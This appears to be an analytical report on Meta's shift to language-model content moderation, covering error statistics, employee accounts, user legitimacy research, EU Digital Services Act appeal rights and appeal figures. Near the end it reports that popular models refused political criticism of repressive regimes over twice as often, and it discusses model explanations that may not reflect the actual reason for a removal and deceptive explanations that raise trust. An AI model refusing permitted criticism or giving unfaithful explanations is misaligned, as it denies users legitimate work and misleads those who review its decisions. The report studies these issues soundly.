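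News sites retelling the story disagree about when this happened. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* puts it in 2025. 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026) puts it in 2026 and attributes it to four people familiar with the matter. Social Media Today (2026) also describes it as current in June 2026, but attributes the figure to Meta. The later date is almost certainly right, because Meta still described these systems as an experiment in March 2026.

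The Financial Times' sources said the change would save Meta billions of dollars a year and help pay for its investments in AI. Meta denied that cost was the reason and cited quality. But because Meta plans to automate 90% of some reviews by December, it may find it hard to wait until each model is consistently better than people. Some insiders already thought the rollout was too fast and that Meta lacked adequate measures of the models' performance, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). Meta rejected both criticisms.

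### What "13% fewer mistakes" means

Meta's main evidence is that its models make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers on average and find 10% more violations. It gave these figures in June and repeated them in November.

Suppose reviewers remove 100 posts, 90 of them correctly. If "mistakes" means wrongful removals, the models would remove 99 posts correctly and about nine wrongly. Precision would rise from 90% to about 92%, a worthwhile improvement, but about one removal in 12 would still be wrong.

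The figures could also mean something else, because Meta's statement doesn't define a mistake. It also doesn't specify whether the "humans" were contractors or experts, which subjects and languages the tests covered, or who decided the right answers. Meta compares new models with its most experienced reviewers before deployment. If those reviewers also decided the right answers, the tests only measure agreement with them.

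Moderation can also get worse for one group of users while the average improves. The numbers in this table are invented, but they produce exactly the improvement Meta reports.

| | Reviewers' mistakes | Models' mistakes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widely spoken languages | 900 | 720 | −20% |
| Other languages | 100 | 150 | +50% |
| All languages | 1,000 | 870 | −13% |

In its March announcement, Meta (2026) said that the new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, and that it previously covered about 80 languages. These figures don't measure how well the systems work for the people they reach. If Meta published its error rates by language, readers could see whether they follow a pattern like the one in the table.

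Results probably differ by subject too. In March, Meta reported that its models caught twice as much sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. It said they also found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no team had caught before, and helped cut impersonation reports for the most impersonated celebrities by over 80%. These results are much better than the later averages. If the average of 13% includes sexual solicitation, the other subjects must have improved by less than 13% on average, and some may have got worse. Scams are also fairly easy cases in Huang's sense, since hardly anybody thinks a fake shop should stay up, while people are much more likely to disagree about satire or a political insult.

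Users could also see more wrongful removals even if the models are more accurate. A model costs less per post than a person does, so a platform can afford to review more posts. If Meta reviewed three times as many posts with 13% fewer mistakes per post, it would make 2.6 times as many mistakes.

### Meta's published error rates

Meta also publishes a precision figure for its enforcement as a whole. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), people relabel samples of the posts the company has acted on, sometimes with two people per post and a third to settle disagreements. In the third quarter of 2025, precision was over 90% on Facebook and over 87% on Instagram. At the end of June 2026, it was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

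Precision therefore held steady on Facebook and rose on Instagram while models were taking over much of the human review. This is the best public evidence against the view that the change has broken Meta's moderation, but it is indirect because the figure combines decisions by language models, older software and people. Precision also does not measure the violations that Meta misses.

Even small error rates affect many people at this scale. Meta estimated that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of posts, comments and other items that people produced in the third quarter of 2025. At that rate, there could be up to 100 million wrongful removals for every 100 billion items. In the last quarter of 2025, a software bug more than doubled the number of wrongful removals for a very brief period, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

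The prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% in the last quarter of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, and Meta attributes the fall to language models that closed gaps in enforcement. Prevalence is roughly how much of what people see breaks a rule, and Meta estimates it by having reviewers label samples.

That may be right, but Meta seems to have changed how it measures prevalence at about the same time. In March, it announced that AI would help measure prevalence starting with the next reports. A change in labelling alone can move the figure. In late 2025, the estimate for nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, and Meta explained that it had changed how it trained the reviewers who label the samples. Meta could separate the two effects by having people and AI label the same sample and publishing both results.

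Using AI for measurement also creates a risk that the same model will both enforce a rule and check the results. If a model recognises eight out of ten nude pictures and removes them, it will probably miss the other two again when it measures what is left. Pinterest has published a method that partly addresses this. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model labels sampled posts using the written policy, and how the company checks those labels against a trusted set. Pinterest still measures its own results, but outsiders can see how it does so.

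### What Meta's employees describe

On 25 November 2026, the Guardian published much less positive accounts from Meta employees. One said, "It's been really a mess" (quoted in Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Employees said the models struggled with nuance, especially outside English, and removed posts that should have stayed up. Users who lost a post or an account found it harder to reach anyone who could help.

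They also described "skeleton teams" of moderators. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports that some teams had shrunk by half or two-thirds, while Harrison Dupré writes that some had only two-thirds or half of their former staff. The two accounts differ, since a team that shrinks by two-thirds keeps one-third of its people, but both imply large cuts.

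Employees can reliably report what they observe directly. One tried to contact particular teams about a problem and discovered that they no longer existed. But no single employee can see whether models make more mistakes than people did across billions of posts. Employees mostly hear about cases that drew complaints, which are likely to include many mistakes and few routine decisions that went well.

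Many of them also had reason to be angry. *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Meta cut about 8,000 jobs, a tenth of its workforce, in the spring of 2026 and moved another 7,000 people to different work. But the mistakes these people describe fit what Selvaganapathy and Nasim found about irony and what Shahid and colleagues' experts said about languages other than English. The accounts are credible evidence that these errors happen on Facebook and Instagram, but they don't show how often.

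Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first six months of 2026, so the monthly average rose from about 18 to 110. The count includes only takedowns that come to the group's attention, and more people may have contacted it as it became better known. Some of the accounts may also have broken the rules. Monitors noticed surges in restrictions around major political events in countries such as Brazil and Turkey, when people post more about politics and report one another more. Meta denies any political bias.

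Meta could help settle the matter by publishing how many of those 657 accounts it later restored. In a more thorough test, independent reviewers would examine a random sample of posts that both a model and a person had judged, without knowing which decision was whose. The sample would need to include posts in several languages, both those that stayed up and those that were taken down.

### How a model makes rules without writing any

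People write the rules at both companies, but whoever decides what a vague rule means also makes part of that rule.

Suppose a gardening forum has the rule "keep posts relevant to gardening", and its moderators have never discussed beekeeping. Somebody posts about keeping bees, and the model removes the post as irrelevant, then does the same to the next few. After a month, members have learned not to post about bees. The forum now has a rule against beekeeping posts that nobody wrote and that the moderators may not know about. If the model had allowed the first post, the forum would have ended up with the opposite rule in the same way.

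Human moderators make rules like this all the time, but a moderator who removes the first post about bees will often realise that the question is new, and may ask the other moderators or get into an argument with the person who wrote the post. A model can settle the question without anyone noticing it. One model's reading may also affect many more communities. Thousands of subreddits could write "be civil" and mean quite different things by it, but if the same model interprets the phrase for all of them, their rules may become more alike in practice.

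Asking a model to judge by a rule's intent gives it even more discretion. The wording of "no advertising" covers a member who sells spare seedlings, but the moderators may have intended only to keep shops out. The model has to guess what they wanted, perhaps from a single sentence. If it guesses well, the moderators don't need to write the exception, but otherwise it enforces a rule they didn't write or want.

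Meta's policies are longer and leave less to guesswork. Its models have also learned partly from reviewers' past decisions on appeals, according to heise online. The models therefore reflect many interpretations that people made. But those decisions only cover posts whose authors appealed, and they can't cover slang or conflicts newer than the data. With fewer human reviewers, Meta will also have fewer new decisions to train its models on.

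Switching models can change which posts break a platform's rules. Meta had been using Google's Gemini for moderation and recently told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. If Gemini and Muse Spark interpret the same rules as differently as the models in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* did, some posts that were allowed on Facebook before the switch would count as violations afterwards, even though Meta hadn't changed the Community Standards. Meta could find those posts by running both models on the same sample. Its policy staff could then decide the cases where the models differ, much as experts in OpenAI's 2023 method review cases where they disagree with a model.

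Neither Reddit nor Meta describes going further and letting a model write the rules. Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that appeared in 2026, reportedly has an agent as its moderator, but a person may have written the rules it enforces. Even if the agent wrote them, a forum of AI agents would be a poor guide to how people respond to a model's rules.

On Reddit, moderators can limit how much of this rule-making happens without them. If they send suspected violations to the queue, a person has to accept or reject the model's interpretation of the rule each time, even if hurriedly. If they choose automatic removal, they have to look for new interpretations in the logs. There they would see that the model had been removing posts about bees, but they may not see what it had let through, so they should also read a sample of the posts it left alone. If a decision surprises them, they can clarify the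 rule, for example by adding a sentence about bees, which members can then read before they post.

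## Whether users accept AI moderation and how they can appeal

Someone whose post about beekeeping disappears from a gardening forum may want to know who removed it, why, and how to get it back. Researchers have run experiments on how much users care who makes the decision, and European law gives users some rights to an explanation and an appeal. Nearly all of this research and law concerns applying rules, so whether people would accept a rule written by a model is mostly guesswork.

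### Contractors, algorithms, experts and juries

Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, compared four ways of deciding whether a post stays up: paid contractors, an algorithm, a panel of experts and a jury of users. They collected 58 Facebook posts that might break rules on violence, hate speech or misinformation, and asked 56 people whether each should be removed. They kept nine, nearly all of them the most divisive in their category.

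In the main experiment, 93 American Facebook users each saw four decisions. The researchers chose the post and the outcome at random, then attributed the decision to one of the four processes. After each decision, participants rated five statements from 1 to 5, such as whether they trusted the process and whether Facebook should keep using it, so the total could vary by 20 points. They learned only at the end that the decisions were invented.

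| Comparison | Difference in points | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Experts compared with the algorithm | +1.81 | Yes |
| Experts compared with the jury | +1.68 | Yes |
| Experts compared with contractors | +1.02 | No |
| Jury compared with the algorithm | +0.13 | No |
| Algorithm compared with contractors | −0.78 | No |
| Strongest agreement with the decision compared with strongest disagreement | about +7.4 | Yes |

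Agreement with the outcome affected the ratings far more than who made the decision. Each step up the five-point agreement scale raised the rating by 1.87 points, slightly more than replacing the algorithm with experts did. Agreement alone explained about 27% of the variation in the ratings.

Pan and colleagues had expected the jury to do better than the experts because it is more democratic. But 30% of participants worried that jurors would impose their own views, and a quarter praised the experts' training, although the researchers had not told them the experts' field.

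Given the margin of error, the algorithm could plausibly be about two points behind contractors in perceived legitimacy or slightly ahead, so the result doesn't show that people regard the two as equally legitimate. When participants compared all four processes directly, 51% picked the algorithm as the most impartial, but 34% picked it as the least trustworthy, about the same share as picked contractors. Some of those who trusted it most added conditions, such as a fair design or an appeal to a human.

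The experiment probably overstates how much agreement with a decision matters. It used divisive posts, which people are likely to disagree about, and assigned outcomes at random, so no process could earn a reputation for getting things right. On spam or obvious threats, most people would agree with most decisions. The participants were also bystanders, while *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025) cites research in which frustration was common among people whose own posts had been moderated. The study came out before ChatGPT, so participants were picturing an older kind of algorithm.

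### Other things that affect whether people accept a decision

Users may object to AI moderation mainly in hard cases. Hartmann and colleagues cite work by Ozanne and colleagues suggesting that users are more likely to question an AI moderator's fairness and accountability when the content is ambiguous. This fits Huang's distinction between easy and hard cases.

Users may care more about being able to contest a decision than about knowing that a person supervises the system. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) cites a study in which people saw an algorithm's decision as fairer when they could contest it. The study found no evidence that human oversight had the same effect. This doesn't prove that oversight makes no difference, but it suggests that human reviewers won't make moderation seem much fairer if users can't reach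 them.

How fair people find a moderation decision also depends on the penalty. In *Content Moderation Justice and Fairness on Social Media*, Cai, Patel and colleagues (2024) asked 200 Americans to rate hypothetical moderation decisions on Reddit and Twitter. For sexist or racist posts, participants rated the fairness of a warning at about 4.2 out of 5 and a permanent ban at about 3.7. Their ratings depended much less on whether volunteers or the company's own moderators had made the decision. The experiment didn't involve AI, but a forum worried about how members will react to a language model enforcing its rules could start by letting the model issue warnings but not bans.

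Small changes to a reporting form can also alter how people see the process. Shim and Jhaver (2024), in *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms*, had 2,936 Americans each report a post using one of 54 versions of a form. People found the process more transparent when the form displayed the platform's guidelines, and felt they had more of a voice when it included a text box for their objections. The researchers also varied what the form revealed about the moderator, but they emphasise the effects of the guidelines and the text box.

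None of these researchers asked about a rule written by a model. Pan and colleagues deliberately left rule-writing out of their experiment. They recommend that an independent panel of experts draft moderation guidelines, but their results don't directly support this, because people might trust experts to judge a post and still want a say in the rules.

Researchers could easily adapt their design by showing people the same rule and telling them, at random, that moderators wrote it, that a model wrote it and moderators approved it, or that members voted for it. Some participants should then see the rule used against a post they like. If agreement again has the strongest influence on participants' views, members will mostly judge a drafted rule by what it forbids, and who wrote it will matter most when they dislike the rule.

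### A text box that nobody reads

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) defines legitimacy as recognition by the people under an authority that it uses its power rightfully. This is roughly what surveys measure. A platform can increase this recognition without giving users better reasons to accept its rules, or the reverse.

Suppose the gardening forum adds a text box to its appeal form. If Shim and Jhaver's finding about reports also holds for appeals, members will feel that they have more of a voice. Their survey answers would improve just as much if the software discarded what they wrote and nobody read it, at least until they found out. But they would have no better reason to accept the decisions, because they would only feel that they were participating, and participation is one of the three sources of legitimacy.

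The people interviewed for *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) thought users could disagree with a policy and still see it as legitimate if they believed the process was fair. Pan and colleagues' results suggest that this is optimistic for divisive posts. One interviewee also observed that work on how well moderation functions is often separate from work on how people perceive it. A forum that wants to know whether its text box helps should therefore check how often a member's comment changes a decision, as well as asking members whether they feel heard.

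### One removed post under European law

Suppose a gardener in Lisbon offers spare ornamental poppy seeds on a large social network, and a model removes the post as a drug sale. The removal probably enforces the network's own rules rather than Portuguese law. According to the European Commission, platforms made 99% of their moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 under their own terms. The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, gives the gardener rights at each stage.

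Article 14 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires a platform to publish its content restrictions in "clear, plain, intelligible, user-friendly and unambiguous language". Its terms must cover the tools it uses for moderation, including algorithms and human review. The platform must tell users about significant changes to the terms and apply its restrictions diligently, objectively and proportionately, with regard for freedom of expression.

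When the network removes the post, Article 17 entitles her to a statement of reasons. The statement must identify the rule, explain why the post breaks it and give the facts the network relied on. It must also disclose whether automated tools detected the post or made the decision, and tell her how to appeal. "Your post violates our community standards" would not be enough, and she could reasonably expect to learn that the network took her poppy seeds for drugs.

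Article 20 then gives her at least six months after the decision to complain to the network for free. She might explain that gardeners grow these poppies for their flowers. Qualified staff must supervise the decision on her complaint, and the network can't make it "solely on the basis of automated means". A model could apparently still sort the complaints and prepare a decision for a person to confirm. The article doesn't specify how long that person must spend on it, so approving the model's decision with little or no review might satisfy the wording.

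If the network refuses, Article 21 lets her take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator, for free or for a nominal fee. The network has to cooperate in good faith, but the body's decision isn't binding. She can also go to court.

Small companies are exempt from Articles 20 and 21, but they must still publish clear terms and give reasons. The Act defines terms and conditions as clauses that govern the contract between the provider and its users, and it isn't obvious that a subreddit rule written by a volunteer moderator is one. A user banned from a subreddit may therefore have weaker rights than one banned by Reddit.

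### Whether it matters that a model drafted the rule

The Act regulates how platforms word and apply their rules, but it doesn't require a human to write them. Article 14 requires the rules to be clear, whether a chatbot or a lawyer drafted them. Platforms must also disclose the algorithms they use for moderation, though this doesn't seem to include a model that only helped with the wording. The largest platforms must assess the risks that their terms pose to fundamental rights, so they would be responsible for a rule that silenced legitimate speech, whoever wrote it.

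The Act also affects how platforms can use policy-as-prompt. A platform might publish a short rule and give the reader model a longer, private one. This may be no problem if the longer text only explains the short one, but if it prohibits things that no user could infer from the published rule, the platform is enforcing an unpublished restriction. The duty to announce significant changes also limits how freely a platform can change a rule by editing the prompt.

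Switching models is a harder case because it can change what the network removes without changing its terms. If a new model started removing poppy seeds that the old one had allowed, Article 14 might not require a notice. The gardener would then first learn of the change from the statement of reasons. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* proposes asking whether people know where the rules are and whom to petition when they should change. The network would fail that test even if every document it published was accurate.

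American users have no comparable general right. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court treated social media companies' core moderation decisions as expression protected by the First Amendment, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Aswad & Carozza on Global Free Expression Standards for Content Moderation* (2026). This protection therefore limits what legislatures can order companies to restore. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether it still applies when a company simply has a language model decide what is hateful. The Court didn't answer that question. If judges held that such decisions were not the company's own expression, a platform that delegated more to a model could have less constitutional protection.

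### What the appeal figures show

Platforms reverse a large share of the decisions that users contest. The European Commission counts 165 million contested decisions since the Digital Services Act (DSA) began to apply. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* totals the figures that the largest platforms reported for the second half of 2025. Outside bodies such as Appeals Centre Europe also publish figures, in its case in the *Transparency Report* (2026).

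| Cases | Source | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 165 million complaints to platforms | European Commission | About two years | 30% reversed |
| 45.3 million complaints to very large platforms | Maynard | Second half of 2025 | 39.1% fully or partly reversed |
| More than 1,800 outside disputes over Facebook, Instagram and TikTok | European Commission | First half of 2025 | 52% of closed cases overturned |
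| Outside disputes over removals under rules on restricted goods | Appeals Centre Europe | April 2025 to March 2026 | Centre disagreed with about 65% |

The poppy seeds would belong in the last row, and the gardener could find it somewhat encouraging. But these totals combine decisions by models and people, so they don't show which are wrong more often. TikTok, Meta and Google also account for most of Maynard's total.

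The outside bodies handle only a tiny and unusual share of complaints. Five of them reported tens of thousands of eligible disputes, according to the DSA Observatory's *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, compared with 165 million complaints. The people who persist that far probably have stronger cases than most. Platforms also often fail to cooperate. Appeals Centre Europe reports that in the vast majority of disputes over suspended accounts, platforms were unable or unwilling to supply the content it needed for an independent review.

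A reversal rate covers only the removals that users appeal, so a rate of 39% doesn't mean that 39% of all removals were wrong. Suppose the gardening forum's reader model removes 200 posts in a month, users appeal 30 of the removals, and moderators restore 12 posts. The reversal rate is 40%, but the moderators have conceded mistakes in only 6% of all removals. The true error rate could be higher, because some users whose posts were wrongly removed won't have appealed.

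Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, turn this into a formal test. The three work at Meta, and their paper is purely theoretical. Let *D* be the number of removals, *R* the number later reversed, and *b* the share of mistakes that the platform has promised not to exceed. Some reversals don't concede a mistake, for example when a moderator restores a post as a favour or because of new evidence. If *ε* is the largest plausible share of such reversals, the platform has missed its target whenever

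(1 − *ε*) × *R* / *D* > *b*

If the forum had promised at most 5% mistakes, its 12 reversals would show that it had broken the promise, unless two or more of them were favours rather than corrections of mistakes. This test doesn't assume that the people who appeal are typical. If fewer people appeal, it detects fewer failures, but the ones it detects are still real.

The test can show that the model missed its target, but not that it met it. The model could have missed its target even if moderators had restored just three posts. Moderators could also pass the test by rejecting every appeal. A "mistake" means a departure from the platform's own policy, so correctly applying a bad rule doesn't count as one. The test also gives less protection to people who seldom appeal, perhaps because the form isn't in their language.

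User reports give a similar limit on recall. If a platform correctly removed at most a million posts and later confirmed 140,000 violations it had first left up, its recall can't exceed 1,000,000 ÷ 1,140,000, or about 88%. This holds only if the million includes such posts removed by any method and the later removals corrected actual mistakes.

The Act requires platforms to publish error rates for their automated moderation, and a common template now includes precision and recall. But Agarwal and colleagues point out that platforms don't have to set a target in advance, so reversals on appeal can't show that a platform missed one. The Act also leaves "accuracy" undefined. A platform could define it as the share of decisions that nobody successfully appealed, and then improve its score by granting fewer appeals. The simplest remedy they propose is to have platforms publish a target for each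 kind of content, set independently of their appeal results.

### Who should decide an appeal

York and McSherry (2026) argue in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* that human moderators should decide every appeal promptly and that users should be able to add context. They write for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group that argued in 2020 that automated moderation should be temporary. The group now accepts that it is permanent and makes eight recommendations to companies and lawmakers. Companies should use automation to help human moderators rather than replace them, disclose when they use it, and audit it for bias, especially in less widely spoken languages and conflict zones. Lawmakers should avoid laws that effectively force platforms to automate.

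Some evidence supports keeping human reviewers for appeals in particular. *The Gray Area* (2026), which used five years of moderation records from 24 subreddits, found that language models did worse on cases that moderators disputed than on undisputed ones, and matched moderators' removals more consistently than their approvals. An appeal is by definition a disputed case, and the person filing it is asking for an approval, so a model's average accuracy on ordinary posts is a poor guide to how it would handle appeals. A model that reviews its own decision may also repeat its original misreading.

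One objection is cost. If a person spent one minute on each of those 165 million complaints, the work would take about 2.75 million hours. Over two years, that is around 860 full-time jobs across all the platforms, or 8,600 at ten minutes per complaint. This would be expensive but possible for some of the world's richest companies, though complaints would multiply if models removed many more posts. A platform could save some of the time by letting a model pick out the clearest mistakes for quick restoration and leaving any refusals to people.

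The Oversight Board, which hears some appeals against Meta's decisions, has been more welcoming to language models. When Meta announced its plans in March 2026, the Board's co-chairs listed fewer wrongful removals and better explanations among the possible benefits. But in *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues also worried about models "effectively deciding what speech should stay" without human rights at their core. They asked for independent oversight and for Meta to publish its test results. In June, the Board issued its first ruling on account bans and called for a fair appeals process, according to MLex's *Meta's account bans raise human-rights concerns, its Oversight Board says* (2026).

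The Oversight Board is preparing guidance for the whole industry. Its *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) invites comments on when a case should go to a person and how appeals should work. The Board has had early, confidential access to Meta's system, which could make its report much better informed than outside criticism. However, readers will be able to check its conclusions only if Meta lets it publish the evidence.

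Another of the Board's projects tested whether popular models would write political criticism. MLex's *AI systems reinforce political censorship, Meta's Oversight Board says* (2026) reports that they refused more than twice as often when the target was a repressive regime as when it was a more democratic one. A model that won't write such criticism won't necessarily remove it or draft a rule against it, but anyone who asks a model for a rule on political insults should test the draft on posts about several governments.

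### Explanations written after the decision

Suppose the gardener reads in her statement of reasons that her post "offers a controlled substance for sale". If the model chose the label before it wrote this explanation, it is unclear whether the explanation is why the post was removed.

A model's explanation of why a post was removed can, in one sense, justify the removal even if it had no part in causing it, provided the platform stands by the explanation. Judges often reach a view before they write their judgments, and people still treat the written reasons as the court's. The court has to stand by those reasons, since a higher court can overturn the decision if they fail and later litigants can rely on them. A platform could adopt a model's explanation in the same way. It would have to restore the post if the explanation turned out to be false, and apply the same reasoning to similar posts.

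But Article 17 also requires the platform to state the facts it relied on when it decided, and an explanation written later may get those wrong. Chance and Chang concluded that definitions in the prompt changed models' explanations more than their decisions, which suggests that an explanation can change while the decision stays the same. A platform can test an explanation by changing the detail it cites. If the model still removes the post when "poppy" becomes "marigold", the poppies probably weren't the reason. The model may have reacted to the words "seeds for sale" instead. The test can mislead when a post breaks a rule in two ways, but running it on a sample of removals would show how often the explanations are accurate.

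A fluent explanation can do harm if it is wrong. Li and colleagues cite research in which deceptive explanations from language models increased people's trust in fake news more than honest ones did. If moderation works the same way, a platform could reduce appeals by having a model write more convincing explanations. Fewer appeals would mean fewer reversals, so the platform would look more accurate even if it removed just as many innocent posts. The person who reviews the gardener's complaint could also be misled, and should look at the post and the rule before reading the model's explanation.
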